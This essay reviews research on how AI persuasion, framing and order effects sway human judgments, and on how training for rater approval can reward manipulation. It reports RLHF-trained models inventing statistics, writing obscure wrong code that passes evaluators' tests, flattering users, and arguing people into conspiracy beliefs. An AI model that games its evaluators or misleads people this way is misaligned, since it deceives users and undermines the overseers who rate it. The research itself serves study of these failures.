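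Suppose there are thirty good facts in favour of the British monarchy and thirty against it. An AI that recites only one side's facts will move a listener towards that side. Every fact is true and relevant, but the listener's verdict depends on which AI they happened to hear, which has no bearing on whether Britain should have a king. A listener who remembered that the facts were selected would be more cautious. The hope behind debate is that an opposing speaker will help by supplying the missing facts.

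### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Selective use of claims is a problem even when every claim is true, and many of the AI models' claims were inaccurate. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against professional fact-checkers' ratings. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than inaccurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

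The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Reddy M and Karmakar had used the same kind of selection with judges of computer programs, but this study used it to change people's opinions. With open-source models, the selection added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It also made a small open-source model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

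It isn't clear that the false claims make the models more persuasive. When the researchers instructed one large model to make up information, it persuaded people no better than before. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of whatever makes the models persuasive. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Either way, listeners did not reliably notice false claims and mark the speaker down for them. If they had, the less accurate models should have persuaded less.

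### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The 2026 experiments show that people were influenced, but they cannot show whether people were led into error, because there is no known correct answer to whether Britain should keep the monarchy or how much of a bonus a person should give away. To test whether AI can talk people into mistakes, researchers need questions on which one side is known to be wrong.

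Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued either for or against the theory. Arguing against it reduced belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale (10.1 to 14.1), in line with earlier work on using AI to correct such beliefs. Arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points (12.2 to 15.1). An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in these experiments as false, so the increase was mostly in false beliefs. Participants also thought the AI that promoted the theory made the stronger arguments.

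*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) concludes that if AI can persuade people both for and against the same claim, its persuasive power does not depend on whether the claim is true. The averages here fit that conclusion, but 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The truth therefore seems to have had some advantage in producing large changes of mind.

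In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. Part of the fall came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model never really argued for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. In the others, it could still raise belief a little by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Accuracy probably made more difference here than in the political study because there are plenty of true facts to support either side of a policy question, but fewer to support a false conspiracy theory.

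After a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Hearing the case against a theory greatly reduced participants' willingness to post in its favour, but hearing the case for it had little effect on what they would post publicly.

### Quiz questions with known answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-option quiz in which participants earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was also paid for success, tried to steer them towards the right or wrong answer. The study's percentages include people who would have chosen the persuader's option anyway, but participants misled by Claude scored worse than people who took the quiz alone.

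Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave persuaders a harder task. Participants first answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the experiment comparing GPT-5 with human advisors, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant was around 90% confident, and the advisor always argued for the other answer. When that answer was false, the advisor had to persuade someone who had confidently chosen the right one.

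| Share of verdicts that went the persuader's way | AI, true answer | Human, true answer | AI, false answer | Human, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 89% | 85% | 46% | 35% |
| Jones and colleagues | 78% | 65% | 63% | 33% |

In both studies, AI's lead over humans was larger for false answers than for true ones, although the second study was too small to establish that pattern. Human persuaders may be bad at defending a position they know little about or believe is wrong, which protects their listeners. Listeners lose some of that protection when the persuader is a fluent model.

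In another experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust a bad advisor. An AI assistant gave each participant advice on four questions, either all correct or all wrong, and then argued against an answer the participant had confidently got right. Participants who saw the correct answer after every conversation learned quickly, and the always-wrong assistant persuaded only 21% of them, compared with 67% for the always-right one. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 48%, which was not reliably different from the rate for the always-right one. This is a bad sign for questions of value, because nobody can show a judge the correct answer afterwards.

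Confidence helped people who were right. Across the experiments, people who were 50% sure were about as easy to move towards a falsehood as towards the truth. Among those who were 90% sure, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points.

Information wasn't the only influence in these conversations either. Early flattery predicted later agreement, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery has no bearing on a physics question, so agreeing after it is a clearer sign of persuadability than agreeing in response to facts. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and people already inclined to agree may have attracted more of it.

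### How much of this applies to other judges

There are good reasons to doubt that these results predict how AI will affect public opinion. The participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour. Few people would spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about the pension age without pay, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Even paid participants can be careless. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of AI-assisted political argument, discarded 27% of the completed submissions in its first session after quality checks.

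The objection about payment is weaker for the people who rate answers in AI training, since developers pay them for their attention. A more important limit is that these raters often compare finished texts instead of talking to the system, and in the 2025 study a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

The rules of the chat also put the human experts at a disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. The researchers set these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, but the rules slowed the humans down in a contest where speed mattered. The experiments do not show how AI would fare against an expert who speaks face to face, or who has a week to write an essay.

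The shifts were also modest. A firm opponent of a policy who moves from 20 to 33 still opposes it. A 13-point shift matters much more when the judge is nearly undecided, as a rater often is when comparing two good answers. Larger shifts may be possible. The 2025 study estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

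Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, about five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Warmth towards political opponents may fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy with a chatbot for five minutes had lost most of the added warmth within a week.

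This is reassuring for elections months away, but less so for AI training, where a rater gives a verdict right after reading the answer. Developers will train on that verdict whether or not the rater would still agree with it a month later.

A warning may give people some protection when they make a judgment. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with a total of about 3,200 people, in which short warnings reduced the effect of AI persuasion. The experiments measured political attitudes and, in one experiment, a donation, so they do not show whether the warnings helped people spot bad arguments or made them discount everything the AI told them, including what was true.

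## Moral judgments changed by argument, wording and order

Opinions about the pension age depend on both values and factual beliefs, so an AI system that changes those opinions may have changed only the factual beliefs. Moral dilemmas separate the two better, because the experimenter fixes the facts, such as how many people will die, and asks only what someone should do. People still change their verdicts on these dilemmas after hearing an argument. They also change them without an argument, when the experimenter alters only the wording or order of the questions.

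### Chatbots with a moral outlook

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One followed deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they might do. The other followed utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A deontologist would forbid a surgeon from killing one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, whereas a utilitarian who simply counted lives would allow it.

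The researchers preregistered two experiments. In the first, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and gave a new verdict after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 on their own again.

In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a greater good, so the two outlooks disagree. In the other ten, a similar act achieves too little to justify the harm, so both outlooks reject it. A scoring method called process dissociation uses this difference to estimate how strongly each outlook influences a person. Let $r_{\text{agree}}$ be the share of acts the person rejects when the outlooks agree, and $r_{\text{disagree}}$ the share they reject when the outlooks disagree. The utilitarian score *U* and the deontological score *D* are then

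$$U = r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{disagree}}, \qquad D = \frac{r_{\text{disagree}}}{1-U}.$$

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts in the first set and five in the second has *U* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and *D* = 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. *D* is undefined when *U* equals 1, so across the two experiments the researchers excluded five people whose answers were entirely utilitarian.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own outlook. The scores were rescaled so that people typically differ from their group's average by about one unit. On this scale, the deontological chatbot raised the average deontological score from −0.23 to 0.60, and the utilitarian chatbot raised the average utilitarian score from −0.24 to 0.60. In both groups, the score for the other outlook hardly changed.

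Two weeks later the averages were still 0.37 and 0.44, so about 72% of the first shift and 81% of the second remained. Political attitudes returned much further towards their starting point in the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, though those researchers waited longer before asking again. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had absorbed the arguments and weren't just being agreeable. That may be right, but the final test reused the 20 dilemmas participants had discussed with the chatbot, so some participants may have remembered their decisions without having adopted a general outlook.

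The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without discussing them with anyone. Compared with this group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on deontological ones. Part of these differences could come from the extra time that chatbot users spent thinking, but extra thinking alone would not push one group towards deontology and the other towards utilitarianism.

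### From dilemmas to policies

Participants in the second experiment then rated 11 new policies that they were asked to imagine their local government was considering. The chatbots had not discussed policy with anyone. The researchers estimated the chatbots' influence on these ratings by multiplying a chatbot's effect on people's moral scores by the difference in policy ratings associated with a higher score.

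By this estimate, the deontological chatbot reduced people's agreement with ten of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for each of the 11. Agreement fell most for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.88). The policies came from more than one political camp and included a ban on most private guns, legal prostitution, compulsory military service and the torture of terrorists.

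Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, since someone mainly concerned with avoiding wrongdoing may find it safer to leave the law alone than to support a change that could violate a moral rule. The researchers had also expected the utilitarian chatbot to have no consistent effect on views of the policies, since people who agree to judge a policy by its results can still disagree about what those results will be. The chatbot had no significant effect on views of any of the policies.

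The policy estimates are weaker evidence than the changes on the dilemmas because the researchers could randomly assign only the chatbots, not people's moral scores. People with high deontological scores may have disliked the policies for other reasons, such as religion or general caution about change.

### A chatbot that takes the other side

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) challenged people more directly, by asking for their verdict and then showing them an AI-generated argument for the opposite one. The 130 participants, 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83, each judged two versions of the trolley problem.

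In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. At first, 65% of the participants thought it appropriate to divert the trolley, but only 27% thought it appropriate to push the man.

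The researchers used ChatGPT to write one argument for and one against the sacrifice in each dilemma. The arguments were logical, drew on five perspectives and made no emotional appeals. Participants watched a recording of ChatGPT producing the argument against their verdict, read it aloud and judged the case again. Across both age groups, 32.31% reversed their verdict on the switch dilemma and 36.92% on the footbridge dilemma.

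Among the older adults, the figures were 39% and 41%, compared with 23% and 32% among the students. The age difference in reversals was not statistically reliable, although the older adults moved further along the six-point scale in the switch dilemma. Only 12% of the older adults had ever used a language model, compared with 84% of the students, so its novelty may also have affected the older adults.

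People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their verdict. Neither general trust in AI nor earlier experience with language models made a detectable difference. One explanation, which Tamura and colleagues take from other research, is that people check an AI's answer for obvious mistakes and accept it as good enough if they find none.

No participant received a counterargument written by a person, so the results do not show that an AI's argument works better than a human's. The experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument. Some people near the middle of the scale would probably have crossed the midpoint anyway, and others may have taken the challenge as a hint that they were wrong. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone that the AI had not found their judgment incorrect. They had not preregistered the study and describe their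 tests as exploratory.

### The same outcome in different words

A verdict can also change without a new argument. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. They described the programmes to one group by the number of people who would live, and to another by the number who would die.

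| Description | Certain outcome | Gamble | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the two rows offer the same choice. Most people chose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman had found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

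Their explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and that each further life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving *n* people feels as good as the square root of *n*. Saving 200 for certain is then worth about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so the certain outcome looks better. If deaths feel bad in the same way, 400 certain deaths have a value of −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of about −16.3, so the gamble looks better. The change in wording moves the starting point from "everyone dies" to "everyone lives", which reverses the preference.

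More than thirty years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first problem they saw described deaths, compared with 32% when it described lives saved. This difference of 47 percentage points is close to the 50 points in the original experiment. The difference among the other academics was 40 points.

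The psychologist David Mandel has objected that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain outcome would then be better in the "saved" description, so the reversal could be rational. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave each person two problems, one with each description, and answers to the second problem moved towards those people typically gave under the description they had seen first. Mandel's objection can't easily explain this, because the wording of the second problem was the same whatever came before it. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects, and presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact, were affected no less than the others. The researchers leave open the possibility of another rational explanation.

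### Order effects in professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, had already found that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. For the 2015 study, they wanted to give the philosophers the best possible chance of resisting this effect, so they used three versions of the trolley problem, which most of the philosophers knew well. Each participant judged Switch and either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the path of a runaway boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into its path. The table shows the average ratings from all participants, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

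| Case | Rating when shown first | Rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People rated diverting the boxcar as slightly good when they saw it first and slightly bad when they had just judged one of the harsher cases. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Switch and Push got the same rating from 24% of people when Switch came first and from 45% when Push came first.

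The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond if someone described the case differently. They also made them wait 15 seconds before each question. These participants took about twice as long to answer and were less likely to rate the two cases the same, so reflection did change their judgments. But it did not reduce the effects of order or wording, and neither did familiarity with the problems, expertise on them or specialisation in ethics. Among the ethics specialists, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. The difference was smaller among the other philosophers, though the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the order effects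 in philosophers.

The evidence that order changes people's general principles is less consistent. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order of the cases and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Answers about a different principle did shift, with 32% of philosophers who had judged Drop saying that harming one person to help several is morally better if done in a personal, face-to-face way, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push.

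### Emotion and physical contact

Push and Drop differ mainly in whether the killer uses his hands or a lever. Both use one person's death to save five others, yet people rated Push 0.8 points worse. According to one well-known theory, the thought of pushing someone to his death triggers a strong emotional reaction, while the switch dilemma makes it easier to weigh harms and benefits.

On that theory, an unemotional argument should be less able to change verdicts about the footbridge dilemma. Tamura and colleagues predicted this, but their participants reversed on the footbridge dilemma at least as often as on the switch dilemma, even though the arguments contained no emotional appeals. A strong feeling about a case may therefore shape someone's first verdict without stopping a well-organised argument from changing it.

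None of this shows how much an emotional appeal adds. Measuring that would require giving two groups the same reasons, one in a moving version and the other in a plain one. Subtler influences on feeling are harder to interpret. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which a "clean" smell affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction. The result would be more credible if the researchers had predicted both directions in advance.

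### Defending a view one never held

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) changed people's answers after they had given them, which the experiments on framing and order did not do. Participants filled in a paper survey about moral principles and dilemmas in the news. A magic trick then altered the survey so that two of their answers appeared to express the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. The researchers asked them about these reversed positions.

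Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated it in various domains, and that people's liking for the swapped option can increase immediately afterwards.

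People who miss a reversal may still have had a real opinion. They may have skimmed the page or trusted the survey to record their answers correctly. Their arguments for the reversed answers are more troubling, because developers and researchers often ask a judge to explain a verdict to check that it rests on good reasons. A fluent explanation is poor evidence of good reasons if people can just as readily explain a verdict they never gave.

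### When a change of mind is a mistake

In the disease problem, people whose choice depends on the description must be choosing wrongly under one of the two descriptions, unless they have no preference between the programmes. Another problem from Tversky and Kahneman shows that framing can also lead people to choose an option that is worse by any standard.

They asked 150 people to make two choices at once:

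- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) took the certain gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% chose it. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined amounts, all of them chose the better pair. No calculation like this can settle a moral dilemma, so a judge who has made the same kind of mistake may never find out.

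Order is a less clear-cut test than wording because the first case may teach people something about the second. Someone who has just judged Push might realise that Switch also kills an innocent person, and so rate it more harshly. People who saw Switch first rated it before Push could prompt this thought. But most of the philosophers already knew both cases and had had years to notice the similarity. If the order effect came from learning, it should have been smaller among them, but it wasn't.

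Arguments are supposed to change minds, so they need a different test. One approach is to give opposite arguments to similar people. Lyu and colleagues assigned their chatbots at random, so the two groups should have been alike at the start. If one chatbot makes people readier to accept the act in a dilemma on which the outlooks disagree, and the other makes people readier to reject it, at most one group has moved towards the right answer. The experimenter doesn't need to know what that answer is, which makes the test especially useful for questions of value.

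A judge's job is to give a verdict, and if the dilemma has a right answer, the chatbots made one group's verdicts worse on average, though the test can't show which group's. This could be true even if both groups came to understand the dilemma better, one by thinking harder about the people who die if nobody acts, and the other by thinking harder about the victim, who never agreed to be sacrificed.

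It applies less well to the trolley experiment by Tamura and colleagues, because the people who received opposite arguments had disagreed from the start. If the question is finely balanced, someone certain that pushing the man is right and someone certain that it is wrong could both improve by becoming less sure. It is harder to see full reversals in both directions as improvements. Only 35 of the 130 participants approved of pushing at first, and 48 reversed their verdict, so at least 13 must have come to approve of it. If others gave up their approval, one of the two groups went from a right answer to a wrong one, assuming the question has a right answer.

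A lasting change of view is not necessarily an improvement. The two-week follow-up by Lyu and colleagues helps to rule out mere politeness, but people can also be persuaded of a mistake and go on believing it. Asking them whether they stand by their new view is not enough either. Christiano's test requires them to understand how they were convinced, and the choice-blindness experiment suggests that people often don't know how they came to hold a view and will sincerely defend it anyway.

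A more informative experiment would give every participant both chatbots' arguments, half in one order and half in the other. If both halves reached similar verdicts, that would suggest the first argument had provided useful but incomplete information, which the second balanced. If each half sided with whichever chatbot it heard last, the verdicts would depend on the order of the arguments, which has no bearing on the dilemma. Similar verdicts could still be wrong, since both halves could be persuaded by the same bad argument.

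Neither AI study included this comparison. Tamura and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their experiment whether people updated their beliefs sensibly, let the AI do the thinking, conformed, or gave in to undue persuasion.

### Whether clear cases hold firm

Trolley problems are famous because they are hard. A defender of human judgment could say that people waver on them for the same reason they waver between two nearly equal job offers, and that the same people would reliably condemn torturing someone for fun. If so, human judges of value might still be dependable on clear cases, where they already have settled opinions.

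Some of the data support this. Order shifted the average rating of Switch by a full point, but shifted that of Push, which people condemned more strongly, by only 0.3. Tamura and colleagues found that people who were confident in their first verdict on the switch dilemma were less likely to reverse it. Confidence also helped people resist false answers in the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, at least when their first answer was right.

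Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment. Forty percent said yes, and to the researchers' surprise, the order effect was no smaller among them. The researchers found no level of expertise that protected against the effect, though they still doubt that order would sway the philosophers who have written most about these cases. Asking people whether they have made up their minds would therefore do little to identify reliable judges.

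The other difficulty is that people's verdicts on a case can withstand one kind of pressure but change under another. Pushing a man off a bridge is the clearer of the two trolley cases, since 73% of participants in the experiment by Tamura and colleagues rejected it at first. Verdicts on it barely changed with order, yet more than a third of people reversed theirs after reading one argument. Confidence did not fully explain who kept their verdict. The older adults were more confident than the students about the switch dilemma, yet more of them reversed.

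The footbridge dilemma may not be clear enough to count against the claim that people's verdicts on clear cases survive pressure. But if a case counts as clear only when verdicts on it survive pressure, that claim is true by definition and gives no reason to trust a judge in advance. To test the claim, researchers would have to choose the clear cases beforehand and then have a capable model argue against people's verdicts on them. Lyu and colleagues came close, because in half of their dilemmas both outlooks reject the harmful act. But neither of their chatbots argued from an outlook that supported those acts, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have accepted them after hearing a good argument for them.

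## Models trained to win human approval

In the experiments on moral dilemmas, researchers chose the arguments, wordings and orders in advance and measured their effects. AI training adds a search for whatever the judge prefers. If raters have even a mild weakness for some style of presentation, training tends to find and reinforce that style. The same pressure applies when developers train a model against a fixed rubric or a debate judge.

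### Choosing the best of 1,000 answers

Suppose that a judge's score for an answer is the sum of the answer's real quality *Q* and the persuasive effect *P* of its presentation. *Q* and *P* are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. *Q* has a standard deviation of 1, and *P* has a standard deviation of *s*, so a larger *s* means a more persuadable judge. A developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

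Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²). The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, according to a formula in Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The winning score therefore averages 3.24 × √(1 + *s*²). By Reddy M and Karmakar's formula, the winner's expected quality is 3.24 times the correlation between score and quality, which here is 1/√(1 + *s*²):

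$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

| Persuadability *s* | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

A randomly picked answer has an average persuasive effect of zero, however persuadable the judge is. The winning answer's average effect is well above zero even at *s* = 0.5, because the search favours answers that happen to be persuasive. The scores do not show this problem. The most persuadable judge in the table gives the highest winning score, 7.25, to an answer less than half as good as the one an unpersuadable judge would have picked.

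Searching more candidates still helps, but slowly. At *s* = 2, going from 1,000 candidates to a million would raise the winner's quality from 1.45 to about 2.2. Random error of the same size would lower the winner's quality by the same amount, but averaging scores from many raters would reduce that error, whereas it wouldn't reduce a liking for a confident tone that all raters share.

Choosing among finished answers is simpler than training a model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar relationship between the score that the researchers optimised and quality for both methods. It measured quality with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, the gold score first rose and then declined as the trained model moved further from its starting point. The calculation above can't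 produce such a decline.

### When a few answers are extremely persuasive

Suppose instead that presentation makes no difference to 999 answers in 1,000, but the other contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score. The standard deviation of the persuasive effect is then only about 0.32. If the effect were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a judge choosing from 1,000 candidates would pick answers with an average quality of 3.09.

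With the rare trick, the average quality is about 1.4. A pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one answer with the trick, and that answer almost always wins, however bad it is. A pool of only 100 would give a higher average, about 2.3, because most pools of that size contain no trick.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a judge's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the winners falls back to the average for all answers as the score needed to win rises. (In the example with the trick, a very large pool would eventually contain some good answers that also use it, but with a heavy tail there is always a stronger trick to find.) If the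 errors have a light enough tail, as normally distributed errors do, and quality has no upper limit, the winners' expected quality keeps rising.

Training a model to win approval can go wrong even when the judges are very accurate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) estimates that when errors have thick tails, safely selecting the top 1% may require a correlation of 0.99995 between the score and the goal.

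Kwa and colleagues also showed that the usual penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far a model has strayed from its original behaviour, does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score, which would raise its average score a great deal while barely changing its overall behaviour.

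Scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and an automated search for text with extreme scores on one of them found little to exploit. This is reassuring about those reward models, but it doesn't show how human raters would respond to the most persuasive text a capable system could write.

The favourable results for light-tailed errors also assume that errors are independent of quality. One reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier online version of the work, found this implausible. The reviewer argued that an expert may normally judge a research proposal well, but the expert's errors won't look like independent noise if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

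A counterexample from the same discussion shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a judge rates very good and very bad answers perfectly, but makes large, normally distributed errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average. A long enough search will almost always pick one of these ordinary answers, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a large error on an ordinary answer than from real excellence. The search would find better answers if the judge made equally large errors on every answer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the largest errors tend to occur where quality is lowest, and maximising the score lowers quality. Persuasion could plausibly work this way, since rhetoric can raise the score of a bad answer more than that of a good one.

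### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

The best-known attempt to observe this in people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models with RLHF and asked people to evaluate the models' answers before and after training.

One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

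The researchers tried two reward models for the passage questions. One imitated human ratings of arguments about such passages. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, the model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest official tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

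| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely increased. To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted accepted wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

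The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people much less often.

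### What the critics found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. On the passage questions, the reward model was given only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

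The model in training usually lacked the necessary information too, because the code cut each passage to a small fragment. The critics estimated that 86% to 88% of the fragments did not contain enough to determine the answer. When they reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they kept the newer model but again withheld the text that had originally been missing. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline depended on more than the missing text.

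The critics reran only one of the three conditions and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they also found truncated problem descriptions and a limit on program length that might have encouraged dense code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original researchers, the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result.

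In their reply, the original researchers defend leaving out the passage as a deliberate choice. They argue that real raters can't check a long document in a few minutes, so withholding the document from the reward model puts it in a similar position. They add that truncation is common in popular training software. The critics point out that the paper mentioned neither choice, although it presented the setup as ordinary RLHF.

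The criticism undermines the paper as evidence about ordinary training, at least on the passage questions. But the evaluators were real people with the passage in front of them, and they accepted many more wrong answers after a model had trained on a reward for plausibility. How much this matters in practice depends on how often AI developers reward answers that nobody has checked, and a rater who compares two essays on a moral question has no passage to check them against.

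### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them instead of answering honestly and usefully. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to manipulation in commercial systems, though they distinguish this from training on paid annotators' ratings. One well-documented case of trouble with user feedback is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew.

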